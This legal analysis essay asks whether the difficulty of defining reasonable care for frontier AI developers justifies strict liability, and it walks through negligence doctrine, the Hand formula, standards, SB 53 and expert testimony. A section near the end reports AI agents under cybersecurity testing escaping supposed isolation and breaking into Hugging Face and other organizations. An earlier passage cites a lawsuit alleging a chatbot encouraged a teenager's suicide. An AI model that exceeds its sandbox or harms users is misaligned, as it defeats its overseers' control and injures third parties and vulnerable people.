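# The difficulty of defining reasonable care for frontier AI as an argument for strict liability

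## Negligence, strict liability and the argument from one to the other

Tort law lets someone who suffers an injury sue the person or company that caused it and recover money. In the United States it is mostly state law, and judges have made most of it case by case, though legislatures can amend it. It applies to risky conduct by default, so an injured person can sue over a new technology before any legislature has passed a statute about it. This matters for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the systems built on them) because the United States still has little regulation of it. If a model helps a criminal break into a hospital's computers, or encourages a teenager to kill himself, a tort suit is the victims' main recourse against the developer, the company that trains the model and decides whether and how to release or use it.

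Courts would most likely decide a suit against an AI developer under negligence, which makes the developer pay only if it failed to take reasonable care. Ketan Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, describes negligence as the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law. Many legal scholars think it is the wrong rule for this technology. One of their reasons is that judges and juries cannot work out what reasonable care is when the field itself has not. They conclude that developers should be strictly liable, meaning that they should pay for the harm they cause however careful they were.

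### What a plaintiff has to prove

A negligence claim has four elements: duty, breach, causation and damages. Gabriel Weil points out in *The Case for AI Liability* (2025) that these elements vary little from state to state.

Duty is a legal obligation to take care towards people in the plaintiff's position. It is very broad for bodily injury and property damage but much narrower for other losses. In a 2019 case about a gas leak, the California Supreme Court held that the defendant had no duty to guard against purely economic loss. Ramakrishnan warns that a consumer defrauded by a carelessly built AI sales agent may therefore have no negligence claim, in which case the court would not consider how careful the developer was.

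Breach is conduct that falls short of the standard of care, which is what reasonable care requires in a particular kind of case. Causation is the link between the breach and the injury, and it can be hard to show with AI. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a thief who uses a model to steal someone's bank login, and whose victim may never learn that AI was involved. Damages are the harm itself, which the court turns into a sum of money.

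According to the notes to the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 400. Negligence* (2024), one of the state's model jury instructions, the judge decides whether a duty exists and formulates the standard of care. The jury then applies that standard to the facts if reasonable minds could differ about the result. In most cases, though, courts have set no standard more precise than that of a reasonably prudent person in like circumstances, on the ground that circumstances vary too much from case to case. In practice, this leaves the jury to decide most of what reasonable care requires.

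Jury instructions on negligence leave jurors much room to decide what counts as reasonable care. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 401. Basic Standard of Care* (2024), a person is negligent if they do something that a reasonably careful person would not do in the same situation, or fail to do something that such a person would do. The instruction ends: "You must decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted" in the defendant's position. New Mexico's version, in NMOneSource's *13-1601. Negligence (of all persons); definition*, is hardly more specific, referring to acts that a reasonably prudent person would foresee as involving an unreasonable risk of injury. Neither text contains a threshold of acceptable risk or a list of required tests. A jury in a case against a frontier developer would get similar instructions, along with the evidence the parties presented.

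The early lawsuits give some idea of that evidence. The estate of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself, alleges that an OpenAI chatbot encouraged his suicide and that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week to launch a day before Google. Ramakrishnan quotes OpenAI's reply that it tested the model thoroughly, including on users' mental health, and built in guardrails. If the case went to trial on negligence, jurors would have to decide whether a reasonably careful developer would have done more.

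Many disputes never reach a jury. A judge can end a case early by ruling that the defendant owed no duty or that no reasonable jury could find a breach, and the vast majority of viable tort claims settle. Most developers therefore rely on their lawyers' estimates of what a jury would probably decide, and they take precautions and negotiate settlements accordingly. A standard that is hard to define causes problems even in cases that no jury hears, because it makes those estimates unreliable.

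### The Hand formula and residual risk

The most famous attempt to give "reasonable" a definite meaning comes from Judge Learned Hand's opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a case about an unattended barge that broke loose in New York harbour. Under Hand's test, leaving out a precaution is a breach when B is less than P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the accident and L the size of the loss. Economists usually read the formula at the margin, comparing the cost of one more precaution with the expected harm it would have prevented.

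In a hypothetical case, a developer is about to release a model that has a 2% chance of leading to a $200 million harm. An extra round of testing would cost $1 million and cut the chance to 1%, reducing the expected harm from $4 million to $2 million. Because $1 million of testing would prevent $2 million of expected harm, a developer that skips it breaches its duty of care.

Now suppose the developer does run the tests. The next best precaution would cost $3 million and halve the risk again, from 1% to 0.5%, which prevents only $1 million of expected harm. Leaving it out is therefore not a breach. The risk that remains after a developer has taken reasonable care is called residual risk, and here it is a 1% chance of disaster, or an expected loss of $2 million. Under negligence the victims bear this risk, because they have no claim for their $200 million loss if the disaster happens, while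 under strict liability the developer bears it.

A developer under strict liability would still pay for the $1 million of testing, since its total expected cost is then $3 million rather than $4 million. It would still turn down the $3 million precaution, which saves it only $1 million in expected payouts. So if courts apply the formula perfectly and the developer can pay what it owes, negligence and strict liability produce the same precautions. They differ in who bears the $2 million of expected harm that remains after testing, and therefore in whether the release looks worthwhile to the developer.

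Courts apply the formula imperfectly, and the California and New Mexico jury instructions above do not include it. The formula is best treated as a benchmark for what a well-informed court would decide. Much of the dispute about frontier AI is over how far real courts fall short of that benchmark.

### Strict liability as it exists today

American law already imposes strict liability on a few activities, including some that are abnormally dangerous, meaning that they stay highly risky even when people do them carefully. Blasting is the usual example. California uses the older word "ultrahazardous," and the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 460. Strict Liability for Ultrahazardous Activities* (2024) makes those who engage in such activities responsible for the resulting harm "regardless of how carefully they carry out these activities." The plaintiff doesn't have to prove breach,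 but still has to prove that the activity was a substantial factor in causing the harm and that the harm was of the kind one would expect from it. The judge decides whether an activity qualifies by weighing several factors. The category can be narrow. For example, New Mexico's rule on explosives, in NMOneSource's *13-1627. Explosives; ultrahazardous activities; absolute liability*, covers people who use explosives but not those who manufacture, store or transport them. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts are reluctant to add new activities, so including frontier AI would probably take a bold judge or a new statute.

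A third body of law, products liability, mixes strict rules with rules that resemble negligence. It would apply to developers if courts classified AI models as products, but it is unclear whether they will.

### The argument in steps

Spelled out in full, the argument from the difficulty of defining reasonable care to strict liability goes like this:

1. Under negligence, a developer pays for harm only if it failed to take reasonable care.
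2. To apply that rule, a court must be able to say what reasonable care required of the developer at the time.
3. For frontier AI, courts cannot say this reliably, because safety standards are unsettled, experts disagree, and people who know that a disaster happened overrate how foreseeable it was.
4. Negligence will therefore let some careless developers off, make some careful ones pay, and give all of them poor guidance about precautions.
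5. Strict liability does not require courts to say what reasonable care was.
6. Strict liability has no other drawbacks large enough to outweigh this advantage.
7. So developers of frontier AI should be strictly liable for the harm it causes.

The first two steps are ordinary doctrine, and nobody in the debate disputes them. The third is an empirical claim about courts, and it depends heavily on the word "reliably". Juries reach verdicts in most cases they hear, however unclear the subject, so the claim must be that too many of these verdicts would be wrong or that developers could not predict them.

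Step 5 is contested, although it looks true by definition. Strict liability for everything an AI model contributes to would be very broad, and most proposals limit it, for example to abnormally dangerous capabilities. Ramakrishnan argues that a judge could draw such a limit only by making the same judgments about risk and justification that courts make openly in negligence cases.

Step 6 often goes unstated, although several of the economic objections target it. For example, Geistfeld (2026) argues in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that strict liability for AI companies would duplicate insurance that people already hold and raise its total cost. On his account, potential victims could end up worse off even if strict liability made AI somewhat safer than negligence does, because the extra safety might be worth less to them than the extra premiums. This objection would stand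 even if courts were very bad at defining reasonable care. A defect in negligence is a reason to consider alternatives, but showing that strict liability is the best of them requires a comparison.

### Three separate claims about reasonable care

People who say that reasonable care is the wrong standard for frontier AI may mean any of three things:

- Courts cannot tell what reasonable care is.
- Courts can tell, but they do not ask the most important questions.
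- Reasonable care, even if everyone knew what it was, leaves too much risk.

Only the first is about the difficulty of defining reasonable care. Each gives strict liability some support, but the kind of support and the conditions under which it fails differ.

One claim is that courts cannot tell whether a developer took reasonable care. In the invented case, suppose one expert testifies that the extra testing would have cut the risk from 2% to 1%, and another that it would have cut it from 0.2% to 0.1%. On the second expert's figures, $1 million of testing would have prevented only $200,000 of expected harm, so skipping it was sensible. The verdict depends on which expert the jury believes, and the science may not settle who is right. Renee Henson (2024) argues similarly in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds* that the creators of AI admit they do not know what their technology can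 do, and that strict liability suits it because a plaintiff need not prove negligence to win. *Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026) criticizes across-the-board strict liability but calls the rationale understandable, given how hard it is to prove fault in a "black box" of billions of inscrutable numbers.

If that is the problem, strict liability helps by removing the question of care from the trial. But that help is needed only while the ignorance lasts, and a regulator or an industry body could end it by writing credible standards. Ignorance is also not a reason to choose strict liability in particular. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas who debated the matter with Weil, also observes that norms around AI are still forming. He concludes that it is too early to rely on existing tort law at all, and he favoured a federal moratorium on state AI regulation. Negligence law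 could also address the problem itself. Ramakrishnan proposes a malfunction doctrine, which would let a jury infer fault from the way a model failed, without further proof. He thinks that plaintiffs in the most egregious cases could usually find evidence of carelessness anyway, and that the main problem is the expense of finding it.

Weil argues that courts do not ask the right questions, and his argument does not depend on anyone being ignorant. If the driver of an SUV runs over a pedestrian, he observes, a court will ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk to other people or whether a lighter car would have been enough. He expects courts to treat AI the same way, asking whether a company used well-established safety techniques but not whether it was reasonable to build that kind of system at all, given how little anyone knows about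 controlling it.

Suppose the release in the invented case brings $2.5 million in benefits to the developer and everyone else combined, and costs $1 million in testing and $2 million in expected harm. Society then loses $500,000 on it. But the developer ran the tests, so a court that asks only about testing finds no breach. Strict liability makes the developer pay for the harm, which gives it a reason to consider what the court did not, whether the release is worthwhile at all. Well-settled safety standards would not weaken this argument, and might strengthen it, since a clear checklist is easy to satisfy.

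Weil's statement that liability can encourage "optimal rather than merely reasonable precautions" makes sense only if courts consider less than the Hand formula requires. When a court applies the formula in full, the reasonable precautions are the optimal ones.

Ramakrishnan replies that negligence law can reach the decision to release a dangerous model. A second reply is that strict liability introduces its own error when benefits go to people who do not pay the developer for them. If the same release were worth $10 million to society but brought the developer only $2.5 million, strict liability would stop a release worth making. Weil proposes public subsidies for the kinds of AI development that produce such benefits. Ramakrishnan doubts that anyone could target the subsidies finely enough, because a developer would still have a reason to make its model refuse any particular request that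 exposed the developer to a lawsuit.

The final claim is that reasonable care leaves too much risk, even if courts assess it perfectly. A developer could take all the care that a fully informed court would require, and the residual risk would still fall on people who never agreed to it. This is the traditional rationale for strict liability for blasting, and Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* extends it from dynamite and nuclear waste to advanced AI. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* applies it to capabilities: a developer might use state-of-the-art safeguards on a model that could help someone build a bioweapon, and the safeguards might still not be good enough.

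That alone does not justify strict liability, because every activity leaves some residual risk. Driving does, and American drivers are subject to negligence. The argument also has to show that the residual risk of frontier AI is unusually large, which experts dispute. The phrase "too much risk" is also ambiguous. If it means too much for victims to bear without compensation, strict liability is a natural remedy. But it could also mean too much for anyone to create. Strict liability may then be too weak, because a developer that expects large enough profits will release the model and pay damages, so a licence requirement or a ban would fit better. Weil writes that the responsible course with such a model may be to hold it back until safety techniques improve.

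Writers easily confuse these claims, and the same evidence can support more than one of them. In a 2024 letter to California lawmakers, the developer Anthropic called AI safety "a nascent field" in which best practices are still a matter for original research. Weil uses this to argue that a developer which follows today's best practices may still not protect the public adequately, though it could also seem to support the view that courts cannot tell what reasonable care is. In his examples, Weil assumes that courts will have little trouble identifying the standard practices. He predicts that a company which does all the usual testing before a release would probably escape liability if someone got around its safeguards.

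There is some tension between saying that nobody can tell what reasonable care is and saying that reasonable care leaves too much risk. An expert who cannot estimate how much a precaution reduces risk will also struggle to estimate how much risk remains. Both claims can be true, since someone can be confident that a risk is large without knowing what reasonable care requires, but anyone who makes both has to justify that confidence.

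### Who stands where

Weil is the main advocate of strict liability discussed here. His case rests more on the narrowness of the court's inquiry and the risk that remains despite reasonable care than on any inability of courts to define care. He also helped design a Rhode Island bill that would make a developer liable when its AI system does something that would be a tort if a human did it, unless the user or a company that modified the model intended or could have foreseen it. Ramakrishnan is the main defender of negligence, but he also wants courts to widen the duty of care and adopt the malfunction doctrine, and he thinks that no liability rule can replace regulation that applies before harm occurs. By his count, scholars who want to replace negligence with something stricter appear to outnumber its defenders significantly, although most of their proposals predate today's general-purpose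 models. In *Untangling AI Liability*, Abraham and Sharkey (2026) take a position in between, under which negligence, products liability, strict liability or a rule created by a legislature would apply depending on the use of AI and the kind of harm.

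## Where courts look for a standard of care, and what frontier AI offers them

When jurors have to decide what a reasonably careful developer would have done, lawyers can show them what other companies do, what technical standards recommend, what statutes require and what the defendant promised. In medicine and a few other fields, the profession's usual practice largely settles the question. Most of these kinds of evidence now exist for frontier AI, and nearly all of the material has appeared since 2023. Whether courts can reliably determine what care required of a developer depends a good deal on how useful that material is.

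Hurwitz and Lu (2026), in *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, looked at how American courts used standards in 107 reported cases, mostly about older technologies. They found that courts nearly always treat a standard only as evidence, so a defendant can lose despite following it or win despite departing from it. The sample is small, and they disclose that ChatGPT wrote the first draft of the survey from their outline and case summaries. At least one footnote merges two different cases. The individual citations need checking, but the overall pattern agrees with long-settled doctrine.

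### Custom

An industry's usual safety practices, called custom, can help either side in a lawsuit. If most companies take a precaution that the defendant skipped, the precaution is probably affordable and the danger well known. If the defendant did what everyone else does, it looks less careless. Custom also predates the accident, so it gives jurors something to judge by other than hindsight.

The leading case on the limits of custom is *The T.J. Hooper*, which Judge Learned Hand decided in 1932. Tugboats without working radio receivers missed storm warnings and lost the barges they were towing. Only some tugs carried radios at the time, and the owners argued that custom did not require them. Hand found the owners negligent anyway. He wrote that common prudence is usually reasonable prudence, but that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available ..." so courts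 have the final say on what care requires. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) attributes the result to the low cost of a radio compared with the value of the lost cargo.

The facts were easy because a radio was cheap, some tugs already had one, and nobody doubted that it could receive a weather report. A court could apply the same reasoning to a developer that skipped a cheap, proven safeguard which a competitor was using. The case is much less helpful when the parties dispute whether a safeguard works. It allows a court to depart from custom, but the court still has to find another standard.

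Choi (2024) argues in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* that ignorance of a commonly used technique would be no excuse, but that reasonable care would not require cutting-edge research that is not yet well established in practice. This rule is sensible for most engineering, but it may excuse frontier AI developers from using many of the most important safeguards, because those are still being researched.

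Courts also have little custom to draw on. Hurwitz and Lu argue that custom deserves weight when it reflects what an industry has learned over time, and a young industry has learned little. They also wonder what "industry practice" means when a few firms set it. Choi sees some grounds for optimism, since commercial developers use similar machine learning methods and the field is small and hard to enter. But companies that build models the same way may still test and release them very differently. Ordinary software is a discouraging precedent because, according to Choi, long efforts to define reasonable development have failed, with factions sharply divided and little evidence that any one approach is safer.

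### Written standards

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, published the best-known American standard, the AI Risk Management Framework, in 2023 and added a profile for generative AI in 2024. Both are voluntary. The International Organization for Standardization has a more formal counterpart, ISO/IEC 42001, and companies can have their management systems certified to that standard.

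These are mostly standards for how a company should manage risk by identifying dangers, testing its systems, documenting its decisions and monitoring incidents. They do not specify how safe a model has to be. Choi points out that NIST leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to "human judgment" and that it acknowledges a lack of consensus on how to measure the relevant properties. In the earlier example of the $1 million test, the NIST framework would help a jury decide whether the developer had a proper process for choosing whether to run the test, but not whether skipping it was reasonable.

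Some documents are more technical, such as the reports developers publish on their own models and on attempts to make those models misbehave. Hurwitz and Lu describe these as quasi-standards. Courts trust an engineering standard more when it looks like a tested and stable summary of expertise, and a company's report on its own product rarely does.

Hurwitz and Lu call the present a "pre-standard phase." Technologies have usually acquired formal standards after years of use and accidents, but governments and companies are writing AI standards before much of that experience exists. Hurwitz and Lu therefore expect courts to use AI standards as evidence, not as safe harbours that protect compliant defendants from liability.

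Much of that evidence will reach the jury through expert witnesses. A judge first decides whether an expert's method is reliable enough to admit the testimony, and the expert's use of standards often affects that decision. Judges will usually admit testimony that explains why a standard applies and connects it to the facts, but may exclude testimony that merely mentions one. They can admit testimony even when no standard was written for the exact situation. In one case that Hurwitz and Lu discuss, the court let an expert rely on "equivalent" standards and treated the objection as a question of how much weight to give the testimony. A jury in an AI case would therefore have plenty to consider, but it might have to choose between experts who use different benchmarks.

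Standards also change, and courts have to decide which version matters. Mississippi's highest court refused to let a 1975 electrical standard prove, by itself, what the industry widely knew in 1974, but a federal appeals court let a plaintiff use a later standard to show that a safer design had been feasible. These distinctions will come up constantly with models that companies revise every few months, particularly since courts often resolve cases years after the events, as Och (2026) notes in *Negligence & AI*.

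The relevance of complying with a standard also depends on the legal theory. Compliance is almost always relevant in negligence, but Pennsylvania excludes evidence of it from strict liability claims about a product's design, on the ground that such claims concern the product and not the manufacturer's conduct. In such a case, a developer could not tell the jury that it had worked hard to meet the NIST framework.

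### Do voluntary standards already have legal force?

Kierans and colleagues go further than Hurwitz and Lu, claiming that voluntary AI standards "already carry legal force" through tort law. Their main example is a suggestion in NIST's 2024 profile that developers devise a plan to halt the development or deployment of a system that poses unacceptable risk. They argue that *The T.J. Hooper* allows courts to demand reasonable practice instead of common practice. They presume that NIST's recommendations are reasonable, given its even-handed reputation and the wide consultation behind the framework. Leading developers also endorsed the framework in their 2023 commitments to the White House. Kierans and colleagues conclude that a developer without a plan to halt breaches its duty of care. Based on evidence from 2024, they thought that many developers had no such plan.

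The tugboat case supports only part of this. Hand held that a court may require more than custom does, but he did not hold that a published recommendation is the measure of reasonable care. A court could therefore decline to follow NIST too. A defendant would point out that NIST invites companies to apply the framework as suits their own needs and resources. The plaintiff would also have to prove causation by showing that the missing plan would have prevented the harm.

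Elsewhere in the paper, Kierans and colleagues say only that courts "may consider" the NIST framework and that voluntary standards are not automatically binding. This weaker claim is sound and close to what Hurwitz and Lu say. The remaining disagreement is over how persuasive such a young standard would be. Kierans and colleagues cite no case in which a court relied on the framework to find an AI developer negligent.

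Recent decisions by developers show how hard NIST's halting recommendation would be to apply. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development when it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*). In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its training for two weeks (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). A plaintiff could use OpenAI's pause as evidence that pausing is feasible, while a defendant could cite Anthropic's policy change as evidence that a safety-minded company may reasonably refuse to promise a pause. NIST's recommendation does not settle the matter because it does not define "unacceptable" risk.

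### Statutes

A legislature can give courts a firmer standard of care by passing a safety statute. Under the doctrine of negligence per se, violating the statute can itself establish breach if the legislature meant it to protect people like the plaintiff from that kind of harm. The usual example is a law that requires headlights at night. The violation must also be logically connected to the alleged carelessness. In *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), New York's highest court did not let a jury infer negligence from the lack of a licence alone when an unlicensed practitioner injured a patient.

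California's SB 53 is the most important American statute on frontier AI now in force. Governor Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025 (Morrison Foerster, *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53*, 2025). It requires large developers to publish a safety framework that covers national and international standards, the security of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the company's internal use of frontier models (Latham & Watkins, *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*). Under section 22757.15 of the California Business and Professions Code, a large developer that fails to publish a required document or follow its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the Attorney General can sue for.

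The findings in California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) state that collective safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks, but the law does not define due care or reasonable care for a jury. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to set out and implement protocols embodying a duty to take reasonable care to avoid models that pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor vetoed it, but even if it had become law, courts would have had to decide what "reasonable" and "unreasonable" meant.

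A violation of SB 53 seems more likely to serve as evidence of negligence for the jury than to establish negligence per se, though the statute is too new to be confident. A developer that published its framework late would be in much the same position as the practitioner without a licence, since the violation would reveal little about how carefully it tested a model. Breaking its own framework is more serious. If a developer promised to isolate dangerous models during testing and then failed to, the violation could be the carelessness that caused the harm. But Hurwitz and Lu note that when a statute gives victims no right to sue, courts often treat a violation as evidence of negligence at most. SB 53 also enforces whatever the developer chose to write, so if every departure from a framework were automatically a breach, the developer with the most cautious framework would face the most liability.

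Compliance with SB 53 would not protect a developer either. Courts treat safety statutes as a minimum unless the legislature has provided that compliance limits liability, and SB 53 has no such provision. Michigan, by contrast, for many years protected the makers of federally approved drugs from most suits. Texas presumes that a carmaker is not liable if it met federal safety standards, though a plaintiff can rebut the presumption by showing that a standard was inadequate. An early version of another California bill, SB 813, would have given developers a defence to some injury claims if a state-approved private body had certified their models.

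Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, an essay by the policy writer Dean Ball, suggests a similar compromise in which a developer that meets industry best practices would in effect get a safe harbour. Fathom, an organization that promotes independent verification of AI companies, also wants experts to set standards of care and keep them up to date. It argues that judges and juries without expertise, ruling years after the event, will tell companies little about what to do now. A certification scheme would address that problem without strict liability. But the certifiers would need to know which precautions work, and like NIST, they would lack agreed measurements.

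New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027 (Mondaq, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, 2026), so it cannot supply a rule for earlier conduct. In the European Union, developers of general-purpose models can show that they comply with the AI Act by following an approved code of practice. Hurwitz and Lu stress that a presumption of compliance with the AI Act is not a standard of care in tort, even in Europe. In 2025, the European Commission withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability that would have given some plaintiffs access to developers' documents. An American jury might still hear about the European code as evidence of which precautions were feasible.

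The White House accord of September 29, 2026, has even less legal weight. Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed it. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. A plaintiff could cite it against a signatory that never appointed an auditor, but it would be little use in a dispute over whether a particular test was good enough.

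### The developer's own policies

When outside standards are limited, the defendant's own policies may be the most concrete standard a court has. Hurwitz and Lu report that courts treat internal policies as relevant but not decisive, and that a company's departure from its own safety practice can be evidence of negligence if the departure increased the risk. Some plaintiffs also argue that a company took on a legal duty by announcing a policy, but courts usually want proof that someone relied on the announcement or that it made matters worse.

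Och, a litigator at Hogan Lovells, expects plaintiffs to quote developers' aspirational statements against them. She advises companies to adopt realistic policies that they can show they followed. This is sound advice for a defendant, but it exposes a weakness in judging a company by its own policies, because a developer can reduce its legal risk by promising less. SB 53 limits this by requiring large developers to publish a framework, but they keep considerable freedom over how strict to make it.

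Comparing companies offers a partial remedy. If one developer's framework requires a safeguard, a plaintiff can use it to argue that a rival could have adopted the same safeguard, much as the use of radios on some tugs counted against the owners of tugs without them. Some of the most useful documents will be harder to get. According to the California Legislature's digest of SB 53, developers confidentially submit summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, and the state's public records law does not cover those summaries. A plaintiff would probably have to seek the underlying assessments from the developer during the lawsuit.

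### A professional standard for AI developers

Medicine is the main exception to *The T.J. Hooper*. Courts generally judge a doctor by what doctors customarily do, not by what a jury thinks they should do. If the profession has several schools of thought, a doctor who follows a minority school has still taken due care. A court can therefore decide a case without working out which school is right.

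Choi suggests that this "customary care" standard arguably fits AI better than ordinary reasonable care. AI practices are changing quickly, and he doubts that courts could distil a single standard for so many kinds of organizations and uses. He thinks customary care would still impose some discipline. Experts would have to testify about the industry's customs, which would make those customs more transparent, and courts could still condemn obviously unacceptable practices. To help courts do so, he recommends compiling lists of the worst AI development practices, as some organizations have begun to do for cybersecurity.

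Choi uses "AI developers" to mean the people who build the systems. Treating them as professionals would probably require malpractice insurance that does not yet exist. Many commentators also think a profession needs licensing, though Choi is not convinced. The alternative is to treat them as ordinary employees, whose employers are liable for their negligence at work. Choi is sceptical of a stricter duty of "utmost care," like the one the law has imposed on innkeepers and common carriers. A duty to take more than reasonable care is no clearer if nobody can say what reasonable care is.

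Hurwitz and Lu doubt that courts will extend the medical model, in which they defer to professional custom, to AI. Tort law is not the only check on doctors, who need a licence and answer to a board that can discipline them, but AI engineers have no equivalent. The cases in the survey also showed little sign of courts deferring to technical standards in the same way.

Medical custom comes from a large profession, but there are so few frontier AI developers that a practice at one leading company might count as a school of thought by itself. Almost anything a developer did consistently could then pass as customary. If every developer neglected the same safeguard, victims would recover nothing unless the neglect was obvious.

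Choi's proposal also complicates the case for strict liability, because it starts from much the same difficulty but resolves the doubt in favour of developers rather than victims. Anyone who argues from the difficulty of defining care to strict liability therefore needs a further reason to favour victims, such as their lack of control over the risk or the developer's ability to pay.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

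A July 2026 incident shows how these sources might work together. AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. In its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI concluded that its agents were likely responsible. In its own investigation, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, described the agents as supposedly isolated. A Senate inquiry followed, as Axios reported in *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026), but no lawsuit over the intrusion appears to have become public by early October.

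Suppose that Hugging Face had sued for negligence and had overcome the limits on recovering purely economic losses. Its lawyers could have drawn on several documents:

| Document | Status in July 2026 | Relevance to containing agents under test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NIST's generative AI profile | Published in 2024, voluntary | Suggests a plan to halt systems that pose unacceptable risk |
| SB 53 | In force | Requires a published framework that covers internal use of frontier models |
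| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as published in April 2025 | Company policy | Requires safeguards before release at the "High" level of capability, and also during development at the "Critical" level |
| RAISE Act | Not yet in effect | Supplies no rule for July |
| White House accord | Not yet signed | Supplies no rule for July, though it might help show what was feasible |

The provisions in the table concern containment, but none specifies how strong it has to be. NIST's halting plan would have helped only once someone noticed that the agents had escaped. OpenAI could also have argued that its own framework did not require special safeguards during development because, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), it did not classify any model as Critical until September. Hugging Face would have replied that a company's policy cannot determine what the law requires of it, any more than the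 tug owners' custom could.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on July 20. The jury would have had to decide how thoroughly OpenAI should have cut the agents off from the internet, how closely it should have watched them and how soon it should have noticed the intrusion. These questions are fairly ordinary, since companies have been isolating and monitoring computer networks for decades. Fathom itself points to negligence suits over data breaches in which plaintiffs complain that a company lacked firewalls or ignored known vulnerabilities. An expert could use general cybersecurity standards as a benchmark, and the cost of better isolation should be fairly easy to estimate.

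A court would have found it harder to decide how likely such an escape seemed beforehand. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organizations during misconfigured tests dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). Because the disclosure came after the Hugging Face attack, it could not by itself prove what OpenAI should have known. OpenAI might even have used it to argue that other careful companies had made similar mistakes, but under *The T.J. Hooper*, a practice can be negligent even if it is common in the industry.

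American courts generally do not let a plaintiff use improvements made after an accident, such as OpenAI's later changes to its safety rules, to prove that the defendant had been negligent. They may allow such evidence to show that a precaution was feasible, if the defendant denies this. Even then, the jury would have had to decide whether the risk that OpenAI could see in early July justified the precaution.

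## Expert disagreement about risks and precautions

To apply the Hand formula, a jury needs some idea of how likely the harm was. Past accidents give a rough answer for brakes and barges, but no such record exists for the worst harms a frontier model might cause. Experts' estimates of those risks can differ by a factor of a hundred or more.

### How disagreement enters the Hand formula

Suppose a developer could delay a release to do more safety work. The delay would cost $50 million and halve the chance that the model leads to a $10 billion harm. To an expert who puts that chance at 0.01%, the delay would prevent $0.5 million of expected harm, so it would cost far more than it is worth. To an expert who puts the chance at 5%, it would prevent $250 million of expected harm, so skipping it would be clearly negligent.

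If p is the chance of harm without the delay, the delay prevents p/2 × $10 billion of expected harm. That equals the delay's cost when p is 1%, so a cost-benefit test of reasonable care would require the delay only if p is higher than that.

| Chance of harm without the delay | Expected harm the delay prevents | Is skipping it a breach? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01% | $0.5 million | No |
| 0.1% | $5 million | No |
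| 1% | $50 million | Break-even |
| 5% | $250 million | Yes |

These experts disagree only about the initial risk, but a dispute about how well the delay works could also decide the case. If everyone accepts the 5% figure but the delay would remove only a twentieth of the risk, it would prevent $25 million of expected harm, and the developer was right to skip it. At the 0.01% figure, even a fully effective precaution would not be worth $50 million, because the total expected harm is $1 million.

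Some precautions are easy to judge despite the disagreement. On either expert's figures, halving the risk is worth $300,000 but not $400 million. The choice of expert matters only when halving the risk costs between $0.5 million and $250 million. That range is wide, though, and probably includes many of the precautions people argue about, such as longer testing or a later release.

### How courts choose between experts

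Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs expert testimony. A December 2023 amendment made explicit that the party calling an expert must show that the testimony more likely than not meets the rule's requirements. The testimony must help the jury, rest on sufficient facts or data, and apply reliable methods reliably to the case.

The leading decision on expert testimony is *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), in which two families blamed a morning-sickness drug for their children's birth defects. The Supreme Court told judges to screen such testimony by considering whether the expert's theory can be tested, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often the technique gives wrong answers, what standards control its use and whether the field generally accepts it. In *Kumho Tire Co. v. Carmichael* (1999), the Court extended this screening to engineers and other technical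 experts. Many state courts use similar tests, while some still consider mainly general acceptance.

An estimate that an unprecedented disaster had a 5% chance does badly on the *Daubert* factors. Nobody can test it directly, its error rate is unknown and the field does not generally accept it. An estimate of 0.01% has the same problems, so a judge might exclude both. That would hurt the plaintiff, who has the burden of proof and will usually lose without evidence that the risk was large enough to justify the precaution. The judge might instead admit narrower testimony, for example about how often the model helped with cyberattacks in tests, and let the jury draw its own conclusions.

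If both experts testify, the jury may believe either. In the invented case, it only has to decide whether the chance of harm was probably above 1%, not settle on an exact number, and the developer wins if the evidence is evenly balanced. Under Rule 706, the judge can also appoint a neutral expert, but judges seldom do, and that expert would face the same gaps in the evidence.

These rules ensure a court can reach a verdict, but they do not make it predictable. A jury's choice of expert sets no precedent, so another jury could hear the same two experts in a suit over a similar release and believe the other one. A developer would therefore learn little from the first verdict about whether to delay its next model.

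Weil thinks the legal system can tolerate a good deal of expert disagreement. In Daniel Filan's podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, he says he expects "dueling experts" and juries that arrive at only a rough number. He thinks this is good enough as long as juries do not err systematically in one direction, because developers respond to what they expect to pay on average.

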